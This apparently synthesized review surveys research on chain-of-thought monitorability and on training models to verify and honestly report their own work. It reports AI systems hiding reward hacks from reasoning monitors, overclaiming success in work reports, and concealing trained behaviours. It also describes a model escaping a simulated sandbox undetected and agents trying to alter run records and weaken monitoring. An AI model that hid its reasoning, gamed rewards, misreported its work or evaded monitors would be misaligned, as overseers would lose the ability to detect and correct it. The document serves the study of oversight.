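These models were tested on the same kind of task they were trained on. In 2026, another group of researchers asked whether a model that learns not to mention cheating in its reasoning on some tasks also leaves it out on others. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions accompanied by leaked information, such as grading scores or the user's opinion. They told the models to ignore this information but rewarded the answer it suggested.

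The researchers had four sets of such questions. They trained the model on three at a time, together with 800 ordinary knowledge questions, and tested it on the fourth and on a new set in which a user holds a dangerous medical belief. In some runs, they penalised the model if its reasoning revealed that it was using the leaked information. In others, they applied the penalty only to a summary it wrote for the user afterwards.

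With each penalty, the model in some runs kept cheating on the unfamiliar questions while a monitor flagged little or none of its reasoning. This happened on the medical questions too, even when the penalty had applied only to summaries of other subjects. So training can teach a model a general habit of leaving something out, and a developer cannot assume that its reasoning about one subject will stay transparent because the penalties applied only to other subjects.

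The experiments show that carry-over can happen, but the published examples cannot be used to estimate how often. The researchers trained with four random seeds, and their graphs show the clearest examples of the four. The effect was weaker when they removed the special formatting that had marked the leaked information during training. In one such test of Qwen3-8B, the effect appeared for two of the four left-out sets of questions, did not appear for a third, and was inconsistent for the fourth.

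### Objections to the small experiments

A comment on the 2025 research note listed several reasons not to generalise from it. The exploit was so easy that the model hardly had to reason about it. The experiment used only one task, so the model could have learned a trick specific to that task. The penalty applied to the model's explanation of its actions, with the actions removed, which is almost the same as penalising its reasoning. The researchers had also altered the puzzle so that an honest answer was always wrong, and the model could earn a reward only by cheating. Finally, the penalised models completed fewer tasks, so rewards of this kind might not be competitive in practice.

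The researchers agreed with these caveats but said the effect had been easy to produce. The first words they chose to penalise gave clear results. For the penalty based on a language model's judgement, they had to try several prompts, and they reported the first one that seemed to make the penalty work as intended on the output. They also cited the longer run as a reason not to conclude much from the lost performance.

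When a task cannot be completed honestly, researchers know that a model that completes it has cheated, so a fall in mentions cannot mean that cheating became rarer. The drawback is that the penalty cannot lead to more honest solutions, whereas it did in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the model could solve problems honestly.

The models' small size is another reason for doubt. Another commenter expected less spillover in models that distinguish more clearly between their reasoning and their answer, which a model with 4 billion parameters may barely do. The later paper found spillover in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but these are still small. The carry-over experiments address the objection about a single task because they used several. However, picking an answer that the prompt already suggests takes no more reasoning than reading one from a file.

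### When the two parts of a reward conflict

Some experiments have rewarded or penalised reasoning without making it less informative. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed an account in 2026 that predicts which rewards do harm. They divide the total reward into two parts, an output reward that depends only on the final output and a reasoning reward that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation by which the model reaches its answer, and the reasoning reward shapes the words. The account assumes that the words describe the computation reasonably well when training starts. There are three cases:

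- The rewards are in conflict if text that earns a high reasoning reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. Baker and colleagues' experiment fits this case, because editing the tests earned reward and reasoning about it lost reward.
- They are orthogonal if some text can earn the reasoning reward and still describe the computation accurately. For example, a model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can announce in capitals that it will cheat.
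- They are aligned if earning the reasoning reward pushes the model towards computation that also improves its output. A reward for logically sound steps can have this effect.

The researchers sorted pairs of rewards into these cases before training, then measured how well a monitor could follow the reasoning afterwards. The two tasks were putting a hidden flaw into code and tracking a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high in the other two cases. In the coin task, a penalty on length was enough to create a conflict, even without a penalty for bad intentions, because reasoning short enough to avoid the penalty could not clearly spell out each step.

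Models also took longer to learn conflicting rewards, which suggests that they start with a strong tendency to reason openly. This may explain why some earlier experiments with a conflicting reward found no obfuscation. It is also relevant to how much concern is warranted by the brief, accidental penalties that developers have reported from real training runs.

The account is most useful to a developer who knows what behavior the output reward favors. A penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with the output reward only where cheating earns more reward than honest work. If Baker and colleagues had prevented the model from editing the tests, they could have added the same monitor to the reward with less risk. But a developer who knew about every weakness like this could fix them all and would hardly need the monitor. Weaknesses that nobody has found create the conflict without the developer's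 knowledge.

Spillover adds a further complication, because penalties on a model's output can also affect its reasoning. The experiments with output penalties included no reward on the reasoning, so a developer who applied the three cases only to direct penalties on the reasoning would have expected no harm. The conflict arose indirectly, through the shared weights and the link from reasoning to output.

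### Flawed rewards without any penalty

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) removed the penalty. They trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, on three tasks: answering within a word limit, scoring two responses that people had liked equally, and solving programming problems. For each task, they trained one copy of each model with a correct reward and another with a flawed one. The flawed versions rewarded exceeding the word limit, favouring responses from Google's Gemini, or writing programs that passed some tests and failed others.

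With the flawed rewards, the models cheated in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the correctly rewarded copies. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. Yan and Hewitt explain that a model reasons mostly about the task in its prompt. The prompt didn't mention the flaw in the reward, so the model's output could shift towards exploiting the flaw while its reasoning remained about the stated task.

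This is a harsher test than most real training, since each flawed reward encouraged behavior that the instructions ruled out or gave no reason for. Real rewards usually encourage good work as well as some exploits. The monitor also never saw the outputs, and a word count would have exposed every answer that was too long. But the result shows that reasoning can become uninformative even when training puts no pressure on it to look innocent. A developer who has kept the monitor out of training still has to test whether it works on the finished model.

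Yan and Hewitt address this by telling the model what the reward favours. A language model compares attempts that earned different rewards and proposes descriptions of what earned them. The researchers keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward and include it in the prompt during training. The model's reasoning then openly discusses the flaw in the reward. This raised the average by 0.24 and 0.42 on two measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, that combine the detection rate with the rate of correct passes. The method does not stop the cheating, but it lets the monitor detect it, and the developer does not need to know the flaw in advance.

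Some evidence also suggests that developers can repair damaged reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This is measured by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Monitorability improved in all three models with damaged reasoning that were tested, one of which had learned to obfuscate its reasoning when trained against a monitor.

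This training uses neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour, so a developer can still test the result with a separate monitor. But it trains the model's reasoning and output to match, so the developer would need cases of known misbehaviour to find out how much the monitor now catches.

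## Experiments that train models to verify and report on their own work

A developer can ask a model whether its work is correct instead of searching its reasoning for signs of trouble. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) shows that the answer can be unreliable. An agent tried to fetch a list of artworks but received only the opening words of the page. It then claimed that a particular work was number 17 on the list and said, "I've got everything verified now." Training can make such statements more or less trustworthy, depending on what is rewarded.

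### Three ways to reward a verdict

Suppose a model answers a question and then labels its answer correct or incorrect. A developer could give it an approval reward whenever it labels the answer correct, an accuracy reward when the label is right according to an answer key, or a judged reward when a second checker, usually another model, accepts the label. The table compares the approval and accuracy rewards.

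| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Approval reward 1, accuracy reward 1 | Approval reward 0, accuracy reward 0 |
| Wrong answer | Approval reward 1, accuracy reward 0 | Approval reward 0, accuracy reward 1 |

The approval reward is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't train the model to check which it has given. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and before training it approves 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. A right answer is 1.7 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. Training with the approval reward teaches the model to approve all 100, which lowers this ratio to 1. Training with the accuracy reward might teach it to approve 54 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, which raises the ratio to 4.5.

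A judged reward works like an accuracy reward when the second checker is right. If the checker mistakenly accepts 10 of the 40 wrong answers, a model that perfectly predicts the checker's verdicts will also approve those 10, giving a ratio of 4. But if training also rewards the answers, the model may learn to make more of the errors that the checker misses, which would lower the ratio towards 1.

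### Approval rewards created by accident

Few developers would choose an approval reward, but they can create one by accident if they let a judge read a model's claims about its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In the Qwen-AgentWorld project, a model learning to simulate the results of software tools raised its scores by adding assurances of success to the simulated results, without predicting them any better. In the SALMON project, an assistant ended its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, and the developers had to add a principle against this.

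The same researchers examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote about real work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing collections of files. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the files claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of them, so a developer could learn almost nothing about coverage from the claim. The paper suggests that training may contribute to this, because a grader may rate an agent that honestly admits its review was partial below one that convincingly claims it was complete. That is plausible, but the tests measured finished agents and did not vary their training.

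### Verdicts scored against known answers

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested an accuracy reward on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The model first solves mathematics problems, and a program checks its final answers against the answer key, giving 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The model then sees some of its own solutions and predicts their scores, earning the full reward only if its prediction is exactly right. Both tasks train the same weights.

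The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The last column shows how often a model trained on both tasks would have been right if it had rejected all its answers, assuming that they were all in the required format.

| Model size | Trained only to solve: right answers | Trained only to solve: right verdicts | Trained on both: right answers | Trained on both: right verdicts | Right verdicts from rejecting everything |
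|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 35.8% | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 46.6% | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The models trained only to solve problems gave correct verdicts on their answers only slightly more often than they gave correct answers, as a model would if it approved nearly everything. Training them to both solve problems and check their answers greatly improved the verdicts and slightly improved the answers.

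However, part of the gain may come from learning that most answers are wrong. On AIME 2024, the smallest model solved 2.9% of the problems and its verdicts were right 85% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have scored about 97%. The evidence is better on the easier MATH500 test, where the same model solved 55% of the problems and its verdicts were right 76% of the time. Approving every answer would have scored about 55%, and rejecting every answer about 45%.

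Liu and colleagues also used the verdicts to weight a vote among four solutions. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points over an ordinary majority vote, so its verdicts contained some information beyond how many solutions agreed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 0.2 points.

The model needed practice on its own current mistakes. When the solutions came from another model that had already finished training, the model being trained solved problems equally well but judged its own solutions much less accurately.

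One problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. A model trained only to solve problems answered 222 and "verified" this by noting that 222 is even and divisible by 3. The model trained on both tasks answered 2220 and checked that the number ends in 0.

### Rechecking that mostly confirms

Reasoning models often recheck their answers without being asked, although their reward usually depends only on the final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this habit in eight models. They took 3,427 responses from each model to problems from five mathematics tests, found every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next.

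The models kept the same answer in over 90% of these comparisons. Most models replaced a wrong answer with the right one in less than 2% of cases. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of each model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A model that is usually right should usually confirm its answer, so a high confirmation rate alone does not make the checking worthless. How often the model corrects a wrong answer is more informative. In two smaller models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, the next answer after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. This rate did not improve when the researchers increased the share of training examples that contained a successful correction from none to all.

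Training on examples with more rechecking made the models more accurate. Models trained on reasoning that reached its answer six times scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on reasoning that stopped at the first answer, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models compared before and after it. Their first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution from rechecking grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. A passage that begins "let me verify" is therefore weak evidence that a model would have caught an error.

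### When a test can settle only one verdict

An accuracy reward requires someone to know the true result, but software tests can often prove only that a program has a bug, not that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov studied rewards with this gap. Their model receives a program and can call it correct, which always earns b, or call it buggy and supply an input meant to make it fail. If a checker confirms the failure, the model earns r.

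On a buggy program, a false "correct" is a safe way to earn b. Looking for a failing input earns pr on average, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so honesty pays better if

pr / b > 1

One model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training. If the reward is 1 for either verdict, the ratio is 0.735 and bluffing earns more reward than honesty. Raising the reward for a confirmed failure to 1.5 brings the ratio to 1.1, so honesty earns more.

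This comparison predicted the outcomes well across seven sets of experiments with code, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in widespread bluffing, although some runs just above 1 moved towards bluffing before recovering. Just below 1, a model could still become honest if practice raised its success rate quickly enough. In four runs on logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four other runs, the researchers rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the same average rate as at the start, so better attempts brought no extra reward. Honesty collapsed in all four.

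Increasing the reward for honest verdicts eventually leads models to give false ones. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Logic puzzles allow a better solution because a program can check a proof of either verdict. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only verdicts with valid proofs, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

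A model that is unsure of its answer can report more than a verdict of correct or incorrect. It can state a probability q that the answer is right. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which the model gets its best average score by stating the true frequency. The Brier score, introduced above for forecasts, is one. If answers of some kind are right with frequency p, the average penalty for stating q is

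p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. If 70% of the answers are right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and the outcome would not be proper. The average penalty would then be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

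Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with a reward for correctness:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the first c, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With it, a model that states its true chance of success, p, scores p² on average, so a higher chance of success always raises the expected score.

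Some other proper scoring rules fail here because their penalties have no upper limit. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs. They then tested the model on six unfamiliar sets of questions. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The area under the curve measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

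| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind as in training | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model could achieve a low calibration error by stating 62% for every answer, but its area under the curve would then be 0.50. The measured area was 0.69, so the stated confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When training rewarded only correctness, stated confidence did not help make this distinction.

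On unfamiliar questions, confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as before, but it was off by an average of 21 percentage points, down from 40 before any training. The trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A developer could therefore use its confidence to decide which answers to review first, but could not assume that 90% confidence means 90% accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

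### Proofs that another model grades

Proofs written in ordinary language have no answer key, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to match the scores mathematicians had given to proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.

The verifier could correctly predict a low score but invent the flaws it cited as justification. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained just as accurate. But the meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so part of the rise may reflect quirks in its scoring rather than better analyses.

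Before training on self-assessment, the model that wrote the proofs tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues then had it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, with the reward

R = R_format × (0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta)

R_format is 1 if the response has the required format. s is the verifier's score for the proof, and s′ is the model's score for its own proof. R_meta is the rating of the written assessment. The table shows the reward when R_format and R_meta are both 1.

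| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw raises the model's reward if the verifier has also found it. But if the verifier wrongly accepts a flawed proof, admitting the flaw can lower the reward by up to 0.24. The reward therefore trains the model to predict the verifier's score, which matches honesty only where the verifier is right. The formula also uses the plain difference between scores, so a model that is 70% sure its proof will get full marks maximizes its expected reward by claiming full marks.

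The researchers kept improving the verifier as the proofs got better. They ran it many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported, and trained it on the results. By the last two rounds, this process had replaced human labelling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs, which provides evidence from outside this loop. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. Its verdicts were still informative, but the three competitions contain only 24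 problems, too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass.

### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a method for training models to report misbehaviour as well as mistakes. After GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model, answers a request, it is asked for a confession, which is a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainty. Another model judges the confession's accuracy. Its score is used to reward the confession and does not affect the reward for the original answer.

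Suppose a model cheats and earns a reward of 1 for its answer. If the developer deducted 1 for admitting this, the model would do better by staying silent. If the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model keeps the 1 either way and can earn more by confessing. The researchers hope that an accurate confession is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. However, because the rewards are separate, confessing doesn't reduce the reward for cheating.

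*hacktrace* (2026) shows another problem with turning self-reports into a penalty. In training on programming tasks, a penalty based on the model's self-report reduced the reward for even honest, successful solutions by an average of 0.6 units. When the penalty was based instead on a detector fitted to the model's behaviour, the reduction was close to zero. Honest solutions were also somewhat rarer under the self-report penalty, but the difference was not statistically significant.

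GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly reliably before the training, which improved it modestly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the rate of missed misbehaviour after training as low.

In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge for the original task, which was to write sentences with exact numbers of words. The judge spotted about half of the wrong answers at first, but fewer and fewer as the model learned to trick it. Over the same period, the share of wrong answers that the model confessed to rose to almost 100%. The experiment had no comparison run without confession training, so it is unclear how much of this rise the training caused.

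The judge of confessions was also flawed because it tended to give longer confessions higher scores. A model could exploit this by confessing to more faults, real or not. False confessions became slightly more common on some tests.

A researcher at Anthropic questioned whether the method had made the model more honest. OpenAI had looked for intentional omissions in faulty confessions and found none before or after training. The errors came from confusion or ambiguity, so training may only have made the confessions more thorough. The OpenAI researchers agreed that this was possible but did not rule out a gain in honesty.

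A small replication with open models supports the simpler explanation. Models that had not been trained to confess made far fewer false claims about their word counts when they had to number every word first. Without that requirement, they had apparently often just not checked. In the same project, confession training on Qwen3-8B still worked when the prompt encouraged the model to look successful. But when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance, the model confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

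Anthropic researchers trained models to answer honestly in cases where they would otherwise have lied. This raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings, three of which used models trained to lie. Reserving part of the output for honest statements brought no further gain. *Split Personality Training* separates reporting from the main model more completely by training a small set of extra weights and switching them on only for the report. Training these weights therefore cannot change how the main model behaves, but a developer still has to test whether the reports are true.

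*AuditBench* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. After further training not to admit these behaviours, the models confessed to them less often when asked.

False confessions also make a confession weaker evidence that a model has a trait. In tests from *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B was asked about four traits that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed to each in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Suppose a model that has a trait confesses to it 80% of the time. If the false confession rate is 20%, a confession is 4 times as likely from a model with the trait as from one without it. If the rate is 2.5%, it is 32 times as likely.

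Agents may also describe misconduct without treating it as a fault. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited a planted shortcut in a machine learning task. In 59% of them, the agent identified the shortcut in writing or questioned in writing whether the method was valid. In 43% of all the runs, though, the agent named the shortcut and presented it as a success. Developers who looked only for admissions of wrongdoing would miss these cases, but they might find them by asking what the agent had done.

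### Outside facts and judgements

Training models to verify their own work produced the clearest gains when an answer key determined the reward. With an answer key, a model loses reward for calling a wrong answer correct, however persuasive it is, whereas a persuasive false verdict can earn as much as a true one if the reward depends only on another model's judgement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. The DeepSeek verifier falls between these cases because its judgements were initially based on mathematicians' scores, which were also used to test the proofs at the end.

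Even an outside fact, such as a test result, supports only the claim it settles. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that a coding agent can pass its tests by finding the original fix online. In that case, passing the tests doesn't show that the agent solved the problem itself.

In the confidence experiment, part of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar questions, which gives some support to the hope that a model trained on checkable questions will also report honestly on questions that can't be checked. But the unfamiliar questions also had known answers, which is how the researchers could measure the remaining error. A program can check a model's confession about the length of a sentence by counting the words, but the developer has no comparable way to check the model's explanation of why it broke the rule.

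## What developers have seen in real training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and the researchers planted the opportunity to cheat. Developers' accounts of their training runs cover much larger models, a wide mixture of tasks and errors that nobody planned, so they can show whether a problem occurs in practice. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because developers rarely retrain an expensive model with one thing changed, and successive models usually differ in data, design and training. Developers also choose what to publish about their own products, and can only report the errors they notice.

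### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. To estimate what such training does, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Three things changed during the run:

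- Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The first figure measures only what the model wrote. A developer who tracked nothing else would have thought the penalty was working, because a model that had given up most of its shortcuts would also mention them less. The second figure comes from the solutions themselves and suggests the penalty was not working. The third covers only the cases in which the model hacked, so it shows how much hacking a reader of the reasoning would miss.

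If hacking rose by 26%, as the features associated with it did, the combined figures for every 100 hacks at the start of the run would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11 | 46 |

By this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The use of hacking-related words fell much further, perhaps because a model can repeat such words many times in one chain of thought, or discuss a hack it never carries out. A monitor that needs only one clear mention could have caught up to 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end. This loss is serious, but much smaller than in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, where the monitor ended up catching almost nothing.

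Google also had a comparison run, which case reports usually lack. In that run, done after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This makes it unlikely that mentions fade as training goes on, and supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But this is a single comparison between small runs, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a leading model.

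### Similar errors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake with models that it released. It uses language models as graders to score transcripts, and the scores feed into the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that some of these graders could see the reasoning of the models in training. The error affected some reinforcement learning runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and for several models in the Instant and mini series, but not for GPT-5.5. According to the news post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed the error on May 7, 2026, corrected the rewards and asked three outside groups (Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR) to review its analysis.

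OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed. This finding is more reassuring if the tests could detect small changes. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of 200 known cases of misbehaviour in an unaffected model, and the developer then tests it on 200 cases from an affected model. Chance alone would typically make the two catch rates differ by about 3 percentage points, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed.

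Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought at least twice, as Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the more recent case, a technical fault exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. Anthropic reported this for Claude Mythos, but the fault had gone unnoticed long enough to affect Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 too. An earlier fault exposed far fewer chains of thought in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the first error.

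The 8% measures how much of the reasoning the reward function could read, not how often the reasoning changed a score or in which direction. Google DeepMind researchers proposed that harm is most likely when a model is rewarded for a behaviour but penalised for reasoning about it. Google's misplaced penalty fits that description because it targeted shortcuts. A grader that scores helpfulness might ignore a passage about a shortcut, or might lower the score because of it. The difference between the penalty and such a grader could explain why Google saw a large effect and OpenAI saw none. Models in the DeepMind experiments took longer to learn conflicting rewards, so OpenAI's models may instead have had too little exposure.

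These disclosures also show that it is hard to keep a check out of training by policy alone. OpenAI aimed not to grade reasoning, but the error still affected several generations of models. It has since expanded a system that automatically detects such grading and used it to scan earlier training runs.

### Models that need to write less

A check on reasoning can also weaken when nobody trains on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of what people can tell about a system from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If a model can plan something without writing the plan down, it leaves less evidence to read, even if it has never lost reward for what it wrote.

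In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought and their ability to control what the chain of thought contains. Both abilities make written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

A model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down improves as pretraining lowers its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely words. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, and it involves no monitor or reward. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

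draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and finds a strong correlation across models. Newer models tend to improve in many ways at once, so a correlation of this kind cannot show that perplexity alone is responsible. Architecture is one of the other candidates. Press reports describe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, a design that sends its internal activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. This gives the model more room to compute between one written word and the next.

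A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning may still be honest, and a model may be able to control its reasoning but never use this to hide anything. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### The Institute's tests of new models

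The UK AI Security Institute tests several developers' models before release, so it can compare them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

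The clearest change was in unwritten reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网科技, reports that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and the model itself needs far less time.

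Recent models also have more control over their written reasoning. They were better than earlier models at leaving out specified content when the Institute told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests measure how well models can do this when told to, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this could change if agents learned to reshape it. Models' control over their reasoning has not risen steadily from one model to the next, however. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it did not yet exist. A developer who first measures this ability in a later model could therefore wrongly conclude that the ability is new.

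In a third test, the monitor read only a model's actions. The Institute told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts which resources they can use. In the least protected version, a pre-release copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. The newest model tested, which the Institute identifies only by the codename DERWENT, reached 32%.

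The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it got out undetected about 16% of the time, but the 45% shows how well the monitor worked when the model did try. Developers normally use other kinds of monitoring as well. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to review both the actions and the reasoning of another.

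The monitor also caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complex actions. The Institute concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### Telling the causes apart

The cause is easiest to identify for unwritten reasoning. If a model already reasons better without a chain of thought after pretraining alone, a penalty during later reinforcement learning cannot have caused the improvement. The one complication is that pretraining text may include earlier models' output, which could pass on habits those models learned under a penalty.

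Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and it is also the stage at which OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning to their graders. If a new model controls its reasoning better than the last one, the developer cannot tell from this alone whether such an error contributed.

Comparisons between whole models are even weaker evidence about causes. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked drop for GPT-6 Astra. The small run with the misplaced penalty was not part of Argon, so it cannot have caused Argon's decline. GPT-6 Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so a loss of monitorability is likely even if no grader ever saw that reasoning. Neither fact shows how much each cause contributed.

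A developer may also still be able to detect actual misbehaviour when a model scores lower on monitorability tests. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. In these cases their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

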